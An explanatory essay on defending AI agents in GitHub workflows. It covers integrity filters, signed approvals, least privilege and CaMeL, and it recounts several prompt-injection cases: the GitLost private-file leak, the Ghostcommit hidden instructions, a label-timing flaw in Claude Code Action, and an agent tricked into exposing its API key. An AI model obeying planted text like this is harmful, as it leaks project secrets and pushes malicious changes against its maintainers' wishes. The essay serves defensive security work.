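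GitHub also assigns an integrity level to each run, based on its filtering settings. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the memory that agents save between runs has a separate branch for each level. This should keep notes from an agent that reads text by strangers out of the memory of an agent that reads only accepted code. Cline's triage and release workflows shared a build cache with no such separation.

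### A triage agent that must read strangers

GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-04-01* (2026), an automated report from GitHub's own repository for Agentic Workflows, counted 439 removals under the default in seven days, across 13 runs. In every case, the agent required an integrity level of approved and the item was at unapproved or none. One workflow for triaging issues accounted for 235 of the removals and another triage agent for 80, so nearly three quarters of the removals were of text that triage agents had requested.

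These figures show that the default hinders agents whose purpose is to read what outsiders send. They don't measure how often the filter stopped an attack, because they count removals and may count the same issue again each time an agent lists it.

GitHub's guide to repository upkeep resolves this by lowering the minimum integrity level for Repo Assist, its recommended triage agent, to unapproved. GitHub relies on limits on the agent's outputs to contain any harm. An agent allowed only to label and comment can't open a pull request, whatever instructions a stranger puts in an issue. GitHub also states in the guide that Repo Assist sees all incoming content, so that "nothing is silently ignored". This conflicts with the unapproved setting, which still removes issues from people with no association with the project, and most users who report a bug in a small library have never committed to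 it.

The gap helps with security. In the Nakibly and Babo census, nearly all the attacks on other people's projects came from accounts with no association, and a minimum of `unapproved` would have kept the gateway from returning those attacks. It would also have removed honest reports from such accounts. Ruth and Tomasz can set the minimum to `none` and rely on the output limits, or leave it at `unapproved` and read the filtered-out reports themselves. Reading them seems manageable for a library with a few new issues a week, and an approval label can then release the good ones to the agent. A project with hundreds of reports a day would need to set the minimum to `none`.

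### How text rises above its author's level

A harmful line gets the highest integrity level once it is merged. GitHub Next states that an agent whose minimum level is "merged" will never encounter unreviewed outside contributions, but this assumes that somebody reviewed them before merging. The image that hid instructions in the Ghostcommit attack would have reached the merged level along with the plausible AGENTS.md that pointed to it. The level means that a maintainer accepted the change, however closely they read it.

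If Ruth reverts a harmful commit, Git adds a new commit that cancels the change, but the original stays in the default branch's history. By GitHub's definition, the original still ranks as merged, so an agent that looks through old commits could read the harmful line at the highest integrity level. Merging also raises the whole pull request to that level, including its description, even though the maintainer probably concentrated on the code. Ruth could put a refusal label on the pull request to lower its level to none, but GitHub describes these labels as working on issues and pull requests, not on commits or files.

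Bots can also raise the integrity level of text that other people wrote. GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes Dependabot, whose pull requests quote package authors' release notes. The guard labels the whole pull request as approved because a trusted bot opened it. The agent can therefore read release notes by a package author Ruth and Tomasz have never heard of, even though it wouldn't read an issue from the same person.

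Under the information flow rules, text that combines two sources should have only the integrity tags that both sources share. The date library's Dependabot pull requests would rank no higher than the release notes they quote. GitHub's labels apply to whole items, so the guard can't give the quoted part a lower level. A project can add trusted bots to GitHub's list, but I know of no documented setting that removes a built-in one. The project can still block the account or put a refusal label on individual pull requests, but these measures lower or hide the useful part along with the rest.

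A project's own agents can cause the same problem. GitHub's guide lists `github-actions`, the account under which workflows usually post, among the recognised bots. Suppose the date library's triage agent reads a stranger's issue at the unapproved level and posts a summary that repeats the stranger's advice to install a package. If the guard ranks the comment by its account, the comment counts as approved, and a coding agent whose minimum level is approved can read the advice. The writing rule is meant to prevent this by stopping an agent that accepts unapproved text from producing approved text. Maintainers can test whether their version does so by having the triage agent summarise a harmless issue, then checking whether a stricter agent can read the comment.

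### When an attacker has a maintainer's account

If someone steals Tomasz's password, everything they write as Tomasz ranks as approved. GitHub Next acknowledges this limitation and points to the network firewall, the sandbox and the output limits as ways to contain the damage. The thief could also merge pull requests and add approval labels to other accounts' issues, so the harmful text could come from accounts other than Tomasz's.

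Once Ruth notices, she can add the account to the block list. An organisation can do this for all its workflows through a shared variable, which the gateway combines with each workflow's own list. But the block covers only what the account wrote, so a stranger's issue that the thief labelled keeps its approved level. Ruth would have to find those labels and remove them. Blocking also hides Tomasz's genuine issues and comments from the agents, since the list has no start date.

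The xz attacker did not need to steal anything because the Jia Tan account had maintainer status, so the filter would have ranked the account's text as approved and its commits as merged.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that made an agent leak a private file in a public comment. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that ran when someone assigned an issue. The agent could post comments and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The issue looked like a routine message from a colleague and asked for a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file, a short README, and posted its contents on the public issue. Levi traces the leak to a missing boundary between the operator's instructions and untrusted text.

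Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories. The article identifies the agent as Copilot, but the workflow file reproduced in MCP Directory's *GitLost* names Claude Opus 4.6. The model refused the request in one wording and carried it out in another, so its refusals are weak protection against an attacker who can keep rewording the request.

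The workflow included integrity filtering, but Noma's demonstration doesn't establish whether filtering works against outsiders. MCP Directory counts it among the defences that were live and failed, which goes further than the evidence supports. The compiled file it quotes sets a minimum integrity level for the GitHub tools, but the software fills in the value at run time, so the file doesn't show it. If Noma left the setting alone, the value on a public repository should have been "approved". MCP Directory also doesn't give the standing of the account that filed the issue. If Noma filed it from the owner's account, the issue ranked as approved and would have passed the filter. The filter might have removed an issue from a real stranger, unless the issue's text reached the model by a route that the gateway doesn't filter.

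The filter could not have stopped the second half of the attack. GitHub gives everything in a private repository at least the approved level, so the README would have passed a filter with that minimum. That level is correct for integrity, since the file came from people the organisation trusted. The filter limits which text may influence the agent, but the leak depended on where the agent could send what it had read. The output policy let the agent post a comment with any content. GitHub's *gh aw mcpg* describes separate kinds of policy for sources and destinations.

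The same leak could happen with no attacker. A maintainer might ask an agent on a public issue to summarise a problem, and the agent might include details from the private notes. The secret would become public even though every author involved had high integrity. A secrecy rule would stop both leaks, because an agent that had read the private file would have a tag that the public issue lacked.

Several developers objected that GitLost was Noma's own misconfiguration. GitHub's guide to its tools partly supports them. By default, an agent can read only the current repository and public ones, and someone must supply an extra credential for it to read other private repositories. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the condition it tests, and that many organisations probably use one broad credential for convenience. Both points seem right. Projects with the default access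 were not exposed to this leak, but an integrity filter alone was not enough for organisations that had widened the access.

According to GitHub Next's post, Agentic Workflows tracked secrecy but didn't yet enforce it, so filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories. That had begun to change by 12 July, when GitHub merged a pull request that lets projects opt out of new default protections on flows from private to public repositories. GitHub's *feat* (2026) describes two of these protections, an override that restricts the agent to public repositories and a check on the visibility of the place it writes to. A project can switch off both or exempt particular tools from the visibility check, but the compiler's strict mode rejects the blanket opt-out. The change came six days after Noma's report, though the pull request presents it as completing an existing specification.

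Even with these protections, Ruth and Tomasz have little reason to let an agent that answers public issues read their private notes. They can withhold the extra credential and restrict the agent's GitHub tools to the current repository. The restriction is worth setting explicitly because the list of allowed repositories defaults to every repository the token can access.

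## What approvals and signatures vouch for

A maintainer can get a stranger's issue past an integrity filter by adding a label. Agents then read the issue as trusted text, even though the maintainer may only have meant that the bug looked real. An approval, like a digital signature, is someone's statement about something. Before an agent acts on either, the project needs to know who made it, exactly what content it covers, when it was made, and for what purpose.

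Suppose Ruth approves the stranger's pull request on two-digit years. GitHub records her account, the time and the commit she reviewed, but not what she meant by approving it. She may mean that the parser change is correct, that the tests are safe to run, or that the documentation page reads well. She probably hasn't considered whether a coding agent should follow the new advice on that page.

### What the approver saw

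Maintainers read an issue or a pull request's description as a formatted page that hides HTML comments, while an agent receives the raw text. The person who assigned Guan's issue to Copilot had approved an HTML comment they never saw. Changed files are a little safer because GitHub's default view of a Markdown change shows the source, including comments, though a reviewer who switches to the formatted view won't see them.

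Raw text can still mislead. daniel.haxx.se's *Detecting malicious Unicode* describes a test that contributor James Fuller ran on the curl project. In a large cleanup of scripts, Fuller replaced one letter of a web address with a character that looks the same. No reviewer or automated check flagged it. The diff marked the line as changed, but the two versions looked identical. An agent that follows such an address in a setup guide would contact somebody else's server. The warning GitHub (2025) added for hidden characters may not help here, because a look-alike letter isn't hidden.

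SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting software on its way from author to user. SLSA's *Source* requires the code-hosting platform to show reviewers clearly what accepting a change would do. The platform must show changes to plain text, but a readable view of images and binary files is only recommended. The xz attacker hid the backdoor in binary test files.

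### Binding an approval to one version

A contributor can usually keep changing a pull request after somebody approves it. *Split-Second Side Doors* (Proulx, 2025) describes how this affected a bot that NVIDIA used to test outsiders' work. When a maintainer commented that a pull request was fine to test, the bot copied it into a branch of the project's own repository, where workflows could run with the project's secrets. The maintainer's comment didn't include a version, so the bot copied whatever the pull request contained when it made the copy. A stranger who changed the code between the comment and the copy could get an unreviewed workflow into the project, then restore the harmless version before anybody looked.

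Proulx reported this in April 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it within a month by requiring the maintainer's comment to include the commit's hash, a string that Git calculates from the commit's contents and history. Changing either produces a different hash, so a hash always refers to the same version, while a branch name or pull request number refers to the newest one.

Proulx found a similar gap in GitHub's Copilot agent. The agent read an issue about three seconds after a maintainer assigned it, and the issue's author could change the text in that time. GitHub has since fixed this.

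Some projects compare times instead of hashes and refuse to act if the code changed after the approval. This check is easy to get wrong. Jupyter, a project for interactive notebooks, added one in 2024, but its script looked for the time of the last change in the wrong place, found nothing and continued. Proulx advises that a security check should stop the job when it gets an unexpected result. GitHub Security Lab found that a GitHub tool for deploying pull requests compared the time of the approving comment with the date on the commit. The contributor sets that date, so they could backdate a later change to pass the check.

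The general rule is to tie an approval to a commit hash and have the agent or workflow fetch exactly that version. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* applies this rule to the common practice of labeling pull requests "safe to test". A workflow triggered by the label is vulnerable if it fetches the contributor's branch, but not if it fetches the hash recorded with the event. Proulx prefers GitHub's review feature to comments because a submitted review records the commit the reviewer was viewing. A label event records the newest commit at that moment, which may be newer than the one the reviewer was reading.

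SLSA also requires somebody to review any changes the contributor makes during review. It limits each approval to one context, such as one branch of one repository. Reviewed code that moves elsewhere needs another review, because a function that is harmless in a test folder may be harmful in the release script.

The rule gives maintainers some extra work. A contributor who corrects a spelling mistake after Ruth's approval has to wait for her to approve again, although she only needs to read the changes since the approved commit. GitHub can enforce the rule by cancelling approvals whenever a new commit arrives, and GitHub Security Lab notes that projects with this protection were safe from the deployment attack.

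Issues have no commit hash, but a workflow can store a hash of the issue's text when the maintainer approves it, or refuse an issue edited after approval. Approval labels for integrity filtering apply to an item, not to a version of its text, so maintainers should test whether an edited issue keeps its raised integrity level.

### The CodeAnt finding

Anthropic's Claude Code Action tried to freeze its input at the moment of approval. In a project that starts the agent with a label, the action checks that whoever added the label has write access, then ignores comments written or edited after the label was added. In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt AI showed that in version 1.0.185 these two checks could refer to different events (Jha, *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*).

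The action identified the maintainer from the message GitHub sent when the label was added. For the approval time, which it used as the cutoff for comments, it took the newest event in the issue's history with the same label name, whoever had caused it. People with GitHub's triage role can manage labels but can't change code or start the agent. Such a person could move the cutoff forward by causing a later event with the same label, and the maintainer's run would then accept a comment written after the approval.

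CodeAnt tested this on the action's own code, using fake credentials and a local repository. The maintainer asked Claude to copy the latest release approval value from the thread into a file and push it. The late comment contained only a value, with no instructions. In every run where the cutoff had moved, Claude copied the late value, committed it and pushed it. In the matched runs where the cutoff had not moved, the comment never reached the prompt and Claude pushed nothing. Jha doesn't name the Claude model, but this matters little because the model did what the maintainer had asked, and the comment contained no planted instructions that a model could have been trained to refuse.

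Anthropic confirmed the flaw on 13 August and rated it 7.5 out of 10. Jha's account ends on 24 August, with no confirmed fix by then. The attack needs a collaborator who already has the triage role, a workflow that a label starts, a short window before the agent reads the thread, and a task that depends on the comments. Few projects will meet all four conditions. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* treats the flaw as part of a wider pattern, in which what looks like one gate is two decisions joined by a lookup of live data.

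Jha proposes using the same identified event throughout the run, from the permission check to the choice of comments. Checking that the newer event came from the same person would help but isn't enough, since a maintainer may add the same label twice. Until a fix arrives, Jha advises projects to limit who can apply the label that starts the agent. When Tomasz starts an agent, he is also approving what it will read, which he can only do if the input stops changing.

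### How carefully people approve

Tying approval to a version guarantees that the agent gets what the maintainer approved, whether or not the maintainer read it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files in popular GitHub repositories and found that 71.9% of the changes received no substantive review. In 69%, the instruction file changed alongside other files, with a median of four others. Two thirds only added text, so there was no earlier wording to compare it with.

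Yang and colleagues counted a comment as substantive only if it raised a concern. They therefore counted a file as unreviewed even if a maintainer had read it closely and found nothing wrong, so the true share of unread files must be lower than the share they counted as unreviewed. But their sample includes only pull requests on which somebody other than the author had commented, so it leaves out changes that were accepted without any such comment.

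Yang and colleagues gave three AI reviewers the full repositories and checked how many of 1,962 known concerns they raised. Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. People had mostly asked whether a rule was correct, complete, needed or still current, which often depends on what the project wants. The result is weak evidence of how well AI reviewers detect hostile lines, and two AI reviewers immediately caught the plain-text version of the Ghostcommit instruction.

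Reviewers also seem to relax with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in 2025. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. The agents may have improved, though, which would make the extra approvals reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out.

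*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the coding agent asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with an automatic check. Still, neither fact easily explains such a large fall within one session.

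Anthropic's usage data also show that users approve 97% of single permission questions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of those rejections surely concern taste rather than safety, but they show, encouragingly, that people engage with a question when it is about the work as a whole.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company didn't revert more changes afterwards, which is reassuring about ordinary bugs but less so about planted instructions, since nobody reverts those until somebody notices them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the contributors who submitted the most changes to open-source AI projects had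 fewer than 30% of them reviewed.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, and 13% did in February 2026. Projects that skipped reviews did so most often for tests, at 69% of agents' pull requests, compared with 25% for bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often than bug fixes makes sense if the worry is bugs, but it is unfortunate for security, because running the tests was the job that most often leaked a secret in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

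Ruth and Tomasz can't review everything closely, so they should decide which approvals deserve attention. They could require a separate pull request for any change to AGENTS.md. The approval would then clearly apply to the instructions, and there would be only a few such changes a year in a library like theirs.

### What a valid signature proves

Approvals depend on the platform's records, which people outside the platform have to trust, but a digital signature can be checked anywhere. The signer uses a private key to calculate the signature from the exact content. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the content has not changed since.

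Git lets people type any name and email address into a commit, so a signature is needed to tie the commit to a key. GitHub marks a signed commit "Verified" if the key belongs to the committer's account. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a branch can be set to reject unsigned commits, and GitHub uses its own key to sign commits made through its website. The signature on those commits shows that GitHub accepted them from a logged-in account, so someone who logs in with a stolen password gets the same mark.

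A commit's verified mark also records a past check. Since GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024), a commit stays verified after its author's key is revoked or the author leaves the organisation. This keeps old history readable, but a verified commit by somebody who left a year ago doesn't show that they may instruct the project's agents now.

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets people sign files without looking after a long-lived key. The signer logs in through an identity provider, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and signs the file. Sigstore records the signing in a public log. A GitHub workflow can sign files the same way, using an identity that GitHub gives it. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, describe how GitHub uses this signing process to record where and how it built a file.

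A signature alone doesn't show what the signer meant by it. The in-toto project defined a statement format that makes this explicit. Each statement lists files by their hashes and attaches a typed claim, such as "this workflow built these files from that commit", and the signer signs the whole statement. SLSA's build records use this format.

SLSA's source requirements have four levels and cover how a version of the code came to exist. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds an unbroken history and records, made at the time, of who changed what. Level 3 adds rules that the platform enforces continuously on protected branches. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change, so a project with one maintainer can't reach it. At that level, Ruth and Tomasz would both have to approve a stranger's pull request.

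These records are only as reliable as the platform's data. SLSA's tool for checking them relied on the time a project last changed its branch rules. Proulx found that a maintainer could switch the rules off, push a commit and switch them on again without changing the recorded time. GitHub fixed this in July 2025.

| Evidence | Who makes the statement | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
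| Signed commit | The holder of a key, or GitHub for commits made on its website | The commit is unaltered since signing | Whether the signer may change this project |
| Sigstore signature | A person or workflow with a confirmed login | That identity signed this exact file at that time | Whether anybody should trust that identity |
| Signed in-toto statement | Whoever signs it | The signer made this claim about these files | Whether the claim is true |
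| SLSA source record | The hosting platform | How this version was made and which rules applied | Whether the reviewers read it well |

Approvals and signatures don't show that the content is safe. The jqwik release that told agents to delete code came from the project's real maintainer. Properly built malicious source code is one of the problems that build records alone don't solve, according to notes from OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*.

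Signatures don't show authority either. The stranger who adds a hostile line to the date library's AGENTS.md can sign the commit, and GitHub will mark it "Verified". The signature would be genuine, but it would only prove that the line came from the stranger, which is a good reason for the agent to ignore it.

SLSA distinguishes people who may approve changes from people who may only propose them. It also lets a project allow trusted robots to merge without review, provided that nobody can influence a robot's identity or code on their own. An AI agent could meet this condition and still change its behaviour because of a sentence in an issue. A project should probably not let any agent that reads outsiders' text merge without review.

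### Proposals to sign instructions

Several proposals extend signing from programs to the text that steers agents. The most practical one in use covers the skills users install for their agents. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the company signs a skill's whole folder, including scripts and reference files, so a strict check fails if anyone adds a file later. NVIDIA scans and reviews the skill before signing, but says that signing "does not prove a skill is safe".

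*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a signed certificate for each agent, listing its model, the hash of every skill, limits on what it may do, and start and end times. If a skill changes, the agent loses its access. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the vendor could change the code unnoticed. Leaving the agent's memory out of the check is convenient, but it means that text planted there wouldn't affect the certificate.

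*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) links verification to the problem of agents asking for consent too often. An agent using an unverified skill would need a person's consent for every action it can't undo, while one using a verified skill would need consent only for actions outside the skill's declared list. The log of approved actions should then match what the agent did, one for one. In March, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a signing system for skills, like Sigstore's, as future work. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes a related gap for agent cards, the files that describe an agent to other agents. A cluster can confirm a running agent's identity without evidence of which build produced its card.

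The closest thing to a finished tool for checking instruction files is nono, which runs coding agents in a restricted environment. According to nolabs-ai's *nono*, the tool comes from the team that built Sigstore and is approaching version 1.0. When an agent tries to open a file such as AGENTS.md, nono checks the file's hash against a list of known bad files. It then verifies the signature and checks that the signer is on a list of trusted publishers. If any check fails, nono can block the file, warn the user, or only log the event. It checks the hash again when the agent opens the file, so that nobody can swap the contents in between. A project's settings can't weaken the user's own.

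A signature check would have stopped the AGENTS.md that the malicious library in NVIDIA's demonstration wrote during a build, unless the library had access to a trusted key. It wouldn't stop a poisoned file that a maintainer had merged and signed.

### The missing rule

An agent can use any of these tools to check who signed a file, but the project must still decide who may instruct its agents, through which files, and until when. The policy format in an earlier version of nono has one list of file patterns and one list of trusted publishers, and it isn't clear that a project can trust a publisher for the test instructions only. A copy of nono's README gives an example policy that accepts only files signed within the last 30 days. Maintainers would have to sign an unchanged file again every month, and many would soon automate this, which would remove most of the benefit of signing again.

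For the date library, such a rule might let Ruth and Tomasz instruct the review agent on tests and date formats only, through the AGENTS.md file on the default branch, until either of them withdraws the permission. The documentation folder could describe the library to agents but not direct them. Somebody could add instructions for a release, which would lapse when the release is out. Software could enforce most of this, but not the limit on subject matter, which takes judgment about what a sentence means.

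The rule for who may edit an agent's instructions has to be somewhere the agent doesn't take instructions from. If AGENTS.md defined who may edit AGENTS.md, one bad merge would be enough to change both the instructions and the rule. Git hosting platforms already let a project name the people who must approve changes to certain files. But GitHub and the SLSA source requirements have no standard field for permission to instruct agents or for when that permission expires, so each project has to invent its own.

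### Illustration: a marker with a secret key

In their census, Nakibly and Babo found approval markers that anyone could copy. An invented example shows what it takes to make one that strangers can't forge. Ruth and Tomasz want an agent to run an outsider's tests only after one of them has reviewed the code. When Ruth submits an approving review, a job posts a marker in the pull request, and the test workflow checks for it.

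The job and the workflow share a secret key. The job calculates a message authentication code, a short string that nobody can produce without the key:

code = MAC(key, repository | item | commit | action | expiry)

For pull request 214, the fields might be the date library, item 214, the hash of the commit Ruth reviewed, the action "run tests", and an expiry two days later. Without the vertical bars between fields, a repository called "dates" with item 12 would give the same string as one called "dates1" with item 2.

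The workflow reads only the expiry field from the marker. It fills in the other fields itself, using the repository it runs in, the pull request it is handling, the newest commit there and the action it is about to take. It then checks that the expiry time hasn't passed, recalculates the code, and stops if the result differs from the code in the marker. A workflow that read every field from the marker would accept any genuine marker wherever somebody pasted it.

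Each field prevents a different misuse:

| Field left out | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Repository | A marker from Ruth's practice copy of the library works in the real one, where the same commit and the same item number can occur |
| Item | A marker for a pull request into a test branch also works for a second pull request that offers the same commit to the release branch |
| Commit | The contributor changes the code after Ruth's review, and the marker still counts |
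| Action | Permission to run the tests also serves as permission to merge |
| Expiry | Ruth learns of a flaw and changes her mind, but the old marker works if somebody reopens the pull request next year |

Even with all five fields, a marker can be used more than once before it expires. Running tests twice does no harm, but for an action that shouldn't happen twice, the workflow would also have to record which markers it has used.

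The scheme fails if an agent that reads strangers' text can use the key. If the review agent posts the markers itself, a line in a pull request falsely claiming that Ruth has approved could lead it to write a marker with the correct repository, item, commit, action and expiry. The code would be valid because the right key produced it. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the agent uses its authority on a stranger's behalf.

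Hiding the key from the agent isn't enough. The tool nono, for instance, can keep a credential out of the agent's reach and use it on the agent's behalf for permitted requests. If those include requests for a marker, a deceived agent can still ask for one. The signing job must therefore read no outside text and should act only on a review that GitHub attributes to Ruth or Tomasz.

Any program that can check these markers can also create them, because both tasks use the same secret key. GitHub withholds secrets from ordinary workflow runs on pull requests from forks, so those runs can't check the markers. A public-key signature avoids both problems but takes more setup.

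For markers that stay on GitHub, checking the comment's author is simpler and often good enough, since a stranger can't post as the project's bot. The comment's place in pull request 214 already identifies the repository and the item. The workflow still has to compare the commit and the action, and it should reject edited comments, because people with write access can edit other people's comments without changing the author.

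The author check has a serious weakness because a project's workflows usually share the `github-actions` account. If the triage agent also posts under that account and repeats a stranger's text, any marker in the text appears under the trusted name. Ruth and Tomasz can avoid this by giving the approval job its own account, or by dropping the marker and having the workflow check on GitHub whether either of them has approved the current commit. The second option needs no key and leaves nothing in the thread to copy.

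## Limiting what an agent can do with text it cannot trust

A triage agent has to read strangers' issues before anyone has approved them. Approvals, signatures and integrity levels could protect it only by hiding the text it has to sort. If Ruth and Tomasz want such an agent for the date library, they should expect some issue to mislead it sooner or later, and make sure it can do very little when that happens. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its job requires. A triage agent needs to read issues and suggest a label. It doesn't need a shell, which Cline's agent had, or a build cache shared with the release job.

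### One issue's path through GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it legitimately has, according to the company's March 2026 account, *Under the hood*.

Suppose a stranger files the complaint about "3 March 49" and adds instructions for the agent. The library uses the example workflow from GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), which starts when somebody opens an issue and stops after five minutes. The workflow is allowed to add labels from a list of seven, such as bug or question, and post a comment.

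GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages. A first job checks whether the author may start the workflow, but a triage workflow has to let everyone through. Another step cleans the text that arrives with the event. It turns HTML tags into plain text and removes links to sites the project hasn't listed, but it can't remove an instruction in ordinary English. In this example the agent fetches the issues itself, so the text comes through the gateway, where Ruth and Tomasz have set the minimum integrity level to none.

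The agent runs in its own container with read-only access to the repository. The gateway holds the GitHub credentials, and a proxy adds the model vendor's key to each model request, so the agent has neither. A firewall lets the agent reach only listed domains. The agent can't add a label itself, so it records a request to do so. A threat detection job then uses a model to check the recorded requests for signs of an attack. If it finds none, a separate job with write access to issues carries out the requests that fit the workflow's limits.

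| What the planted text asks for | What happens |
|---|---|
| Publish the model key | The agent's container doesn't hold the key |
| Send data to an outside server | The firewall refuses the connection |
| Change the date parser | The workflow includes no such operation |
| Add the label that marks text as safe for agents | The label isn't among the seven |
| Label the bug report as a question | The label goes on |
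| Post a comment with bad advice | The comment appears, unless the threat detection job stops it |

The comment can do more harm than the wrong label because it is free text under the project's name. GitHub filters links out of it, but that would not remove the name of a malicious package. Another agent might also rank the comment as approved. A triage workflow in one of Apache's repositories allows one comment and three labels per run. Ruth and Tomasz could drop the comment and lose only the explanation it gives the reporter.

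The protection is weaker for agents that build software. They need compilers and scripts from the runner, so GitHub gives the container a read-only view of the runner's files and covers selected paths with empty folders. A key that a setup step leaves outside those paths might still be readable.

The strength of these limits also depends on how the project configures them. In GitLost, the agent could read private repositories and comment in public, and the write job posted what the agent requested. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the operations a project can enable, including an experimental one that merges pull requests once they pass the project's policy checks. Enabling it in effect gives an agent with a read-only token a way to change the default branch.

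### A file-reading tool outside the sandbox

In June 2026, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published details of a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action that shows how such limits can fail. Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from their environment, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's own process, where the Anthropic key was still present. In Microsoft's lab, planted text got the agent to read the key and disclose it in a form that GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognise. Microsoft identifies the model only as Sonnet.

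Anthropic had assumed that an agent could reach the secret only through the shell. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which refuses to read the sensitive system files. A maintainer would have had trouble finding the flaw. Microsoft first had an AI model probe the action from outside for an hour without finding it, and succeeded only after giving the model the code and directing its work. Keeping the key out of the agent's container, as GitHub does, protects it even if somebody forgets to restrict a tool.

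Microsoft also describes an attempted attack that needed no secrets. Somebody filed what looked like a feature request in a fork of a large documentation project, where an AI bot could search and read files and open pull requests. The bot opened a pull request that added hidden code to a page. If a maintainer or an automatic rule had merged it, the code would have stolen visitors' session tokens. The workflow gave the bot broad powers with no oversight, so somebody without write access could use it to propose malicious changes.

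Microsoft advises projects to give each workflow its own key with the fewest possible rights, and to watch for unusual use. It also recommends telling the agent in its prompt that issues and pull requests are untrusted, but only as an extra layer that makes the agent more predictable and blocks simple attacks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Microsoft's first piece of advice comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which says an agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

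Willison's three conditions for data theft are similar, but Meta's third property also covers making changes, so the rule applies even to an agent that could merge code without leaking anything. The date library's triage agent complies because it reads text from strangers and adds labels but has no access to anything sensitive. The review agent breaks the rule because it reads a stranger's diff, its workflow has a secret key and a token with write access, and it posts in public. Ruth and Tomasz could keep the secrets away from it, let it read only diffs from trusted authors, or hold its output until one of them has approved it.

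The rule limits the worst outcomes of an injection but doesn't make one less likely, and it works only if the maintainers have classified the agent's access correctly. Counting access by session is a weak point. Cline's triage job reached the release keys through files that a later job loaded, which GitHub calls cache poisoning, and nobody would notice that by looking at the triage job alone. Meta warns that users may confirm a request without reading it, and that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as misinformation in an agent's answer. It gives no figures for how much work the rule prevents. Following the rule mostly takes up the time of whoever has to approve the agent's actions.

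### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces most of that supervision with software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises it. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against the project's policies.

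For triage, the program might fetch the new issue, have the second model choose one of seven labels, and add that label. Text planted in the issue can change which label the model chooses, but it can't add a step, because the planner finished writing the program before the issue was fetched.

FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the main model, but that model chooses its steps as it works, while CaMeL's planner must plan them all in advance. Untrusted text can still affect the values in CaMeL's program. If the task is to email a summary to an address in a document, an attacker who edits the document chooses the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and that a policy uses this record to allow or refuse each tool call.

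The guarantee holds only if the request is trustworthy, so a maintainer loses it by pasting a stranger's issue into the request. It also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL, all running GPT-5.2, and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents handled it safely as data. The second then put the text into its message to the third, whose planner treated the message as its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. A project would create the same weakness if its triage agent passed a summary of an issue to its coding agent as an instruction.

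Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap with a separate channel for data, which the receiving planner never sees. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each:

| Model | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With the separate channel as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
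| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's low rate probably doesn't reflect good judgment, since it completed only 28% of the same benchmark's tasks when it wasn't under attack.

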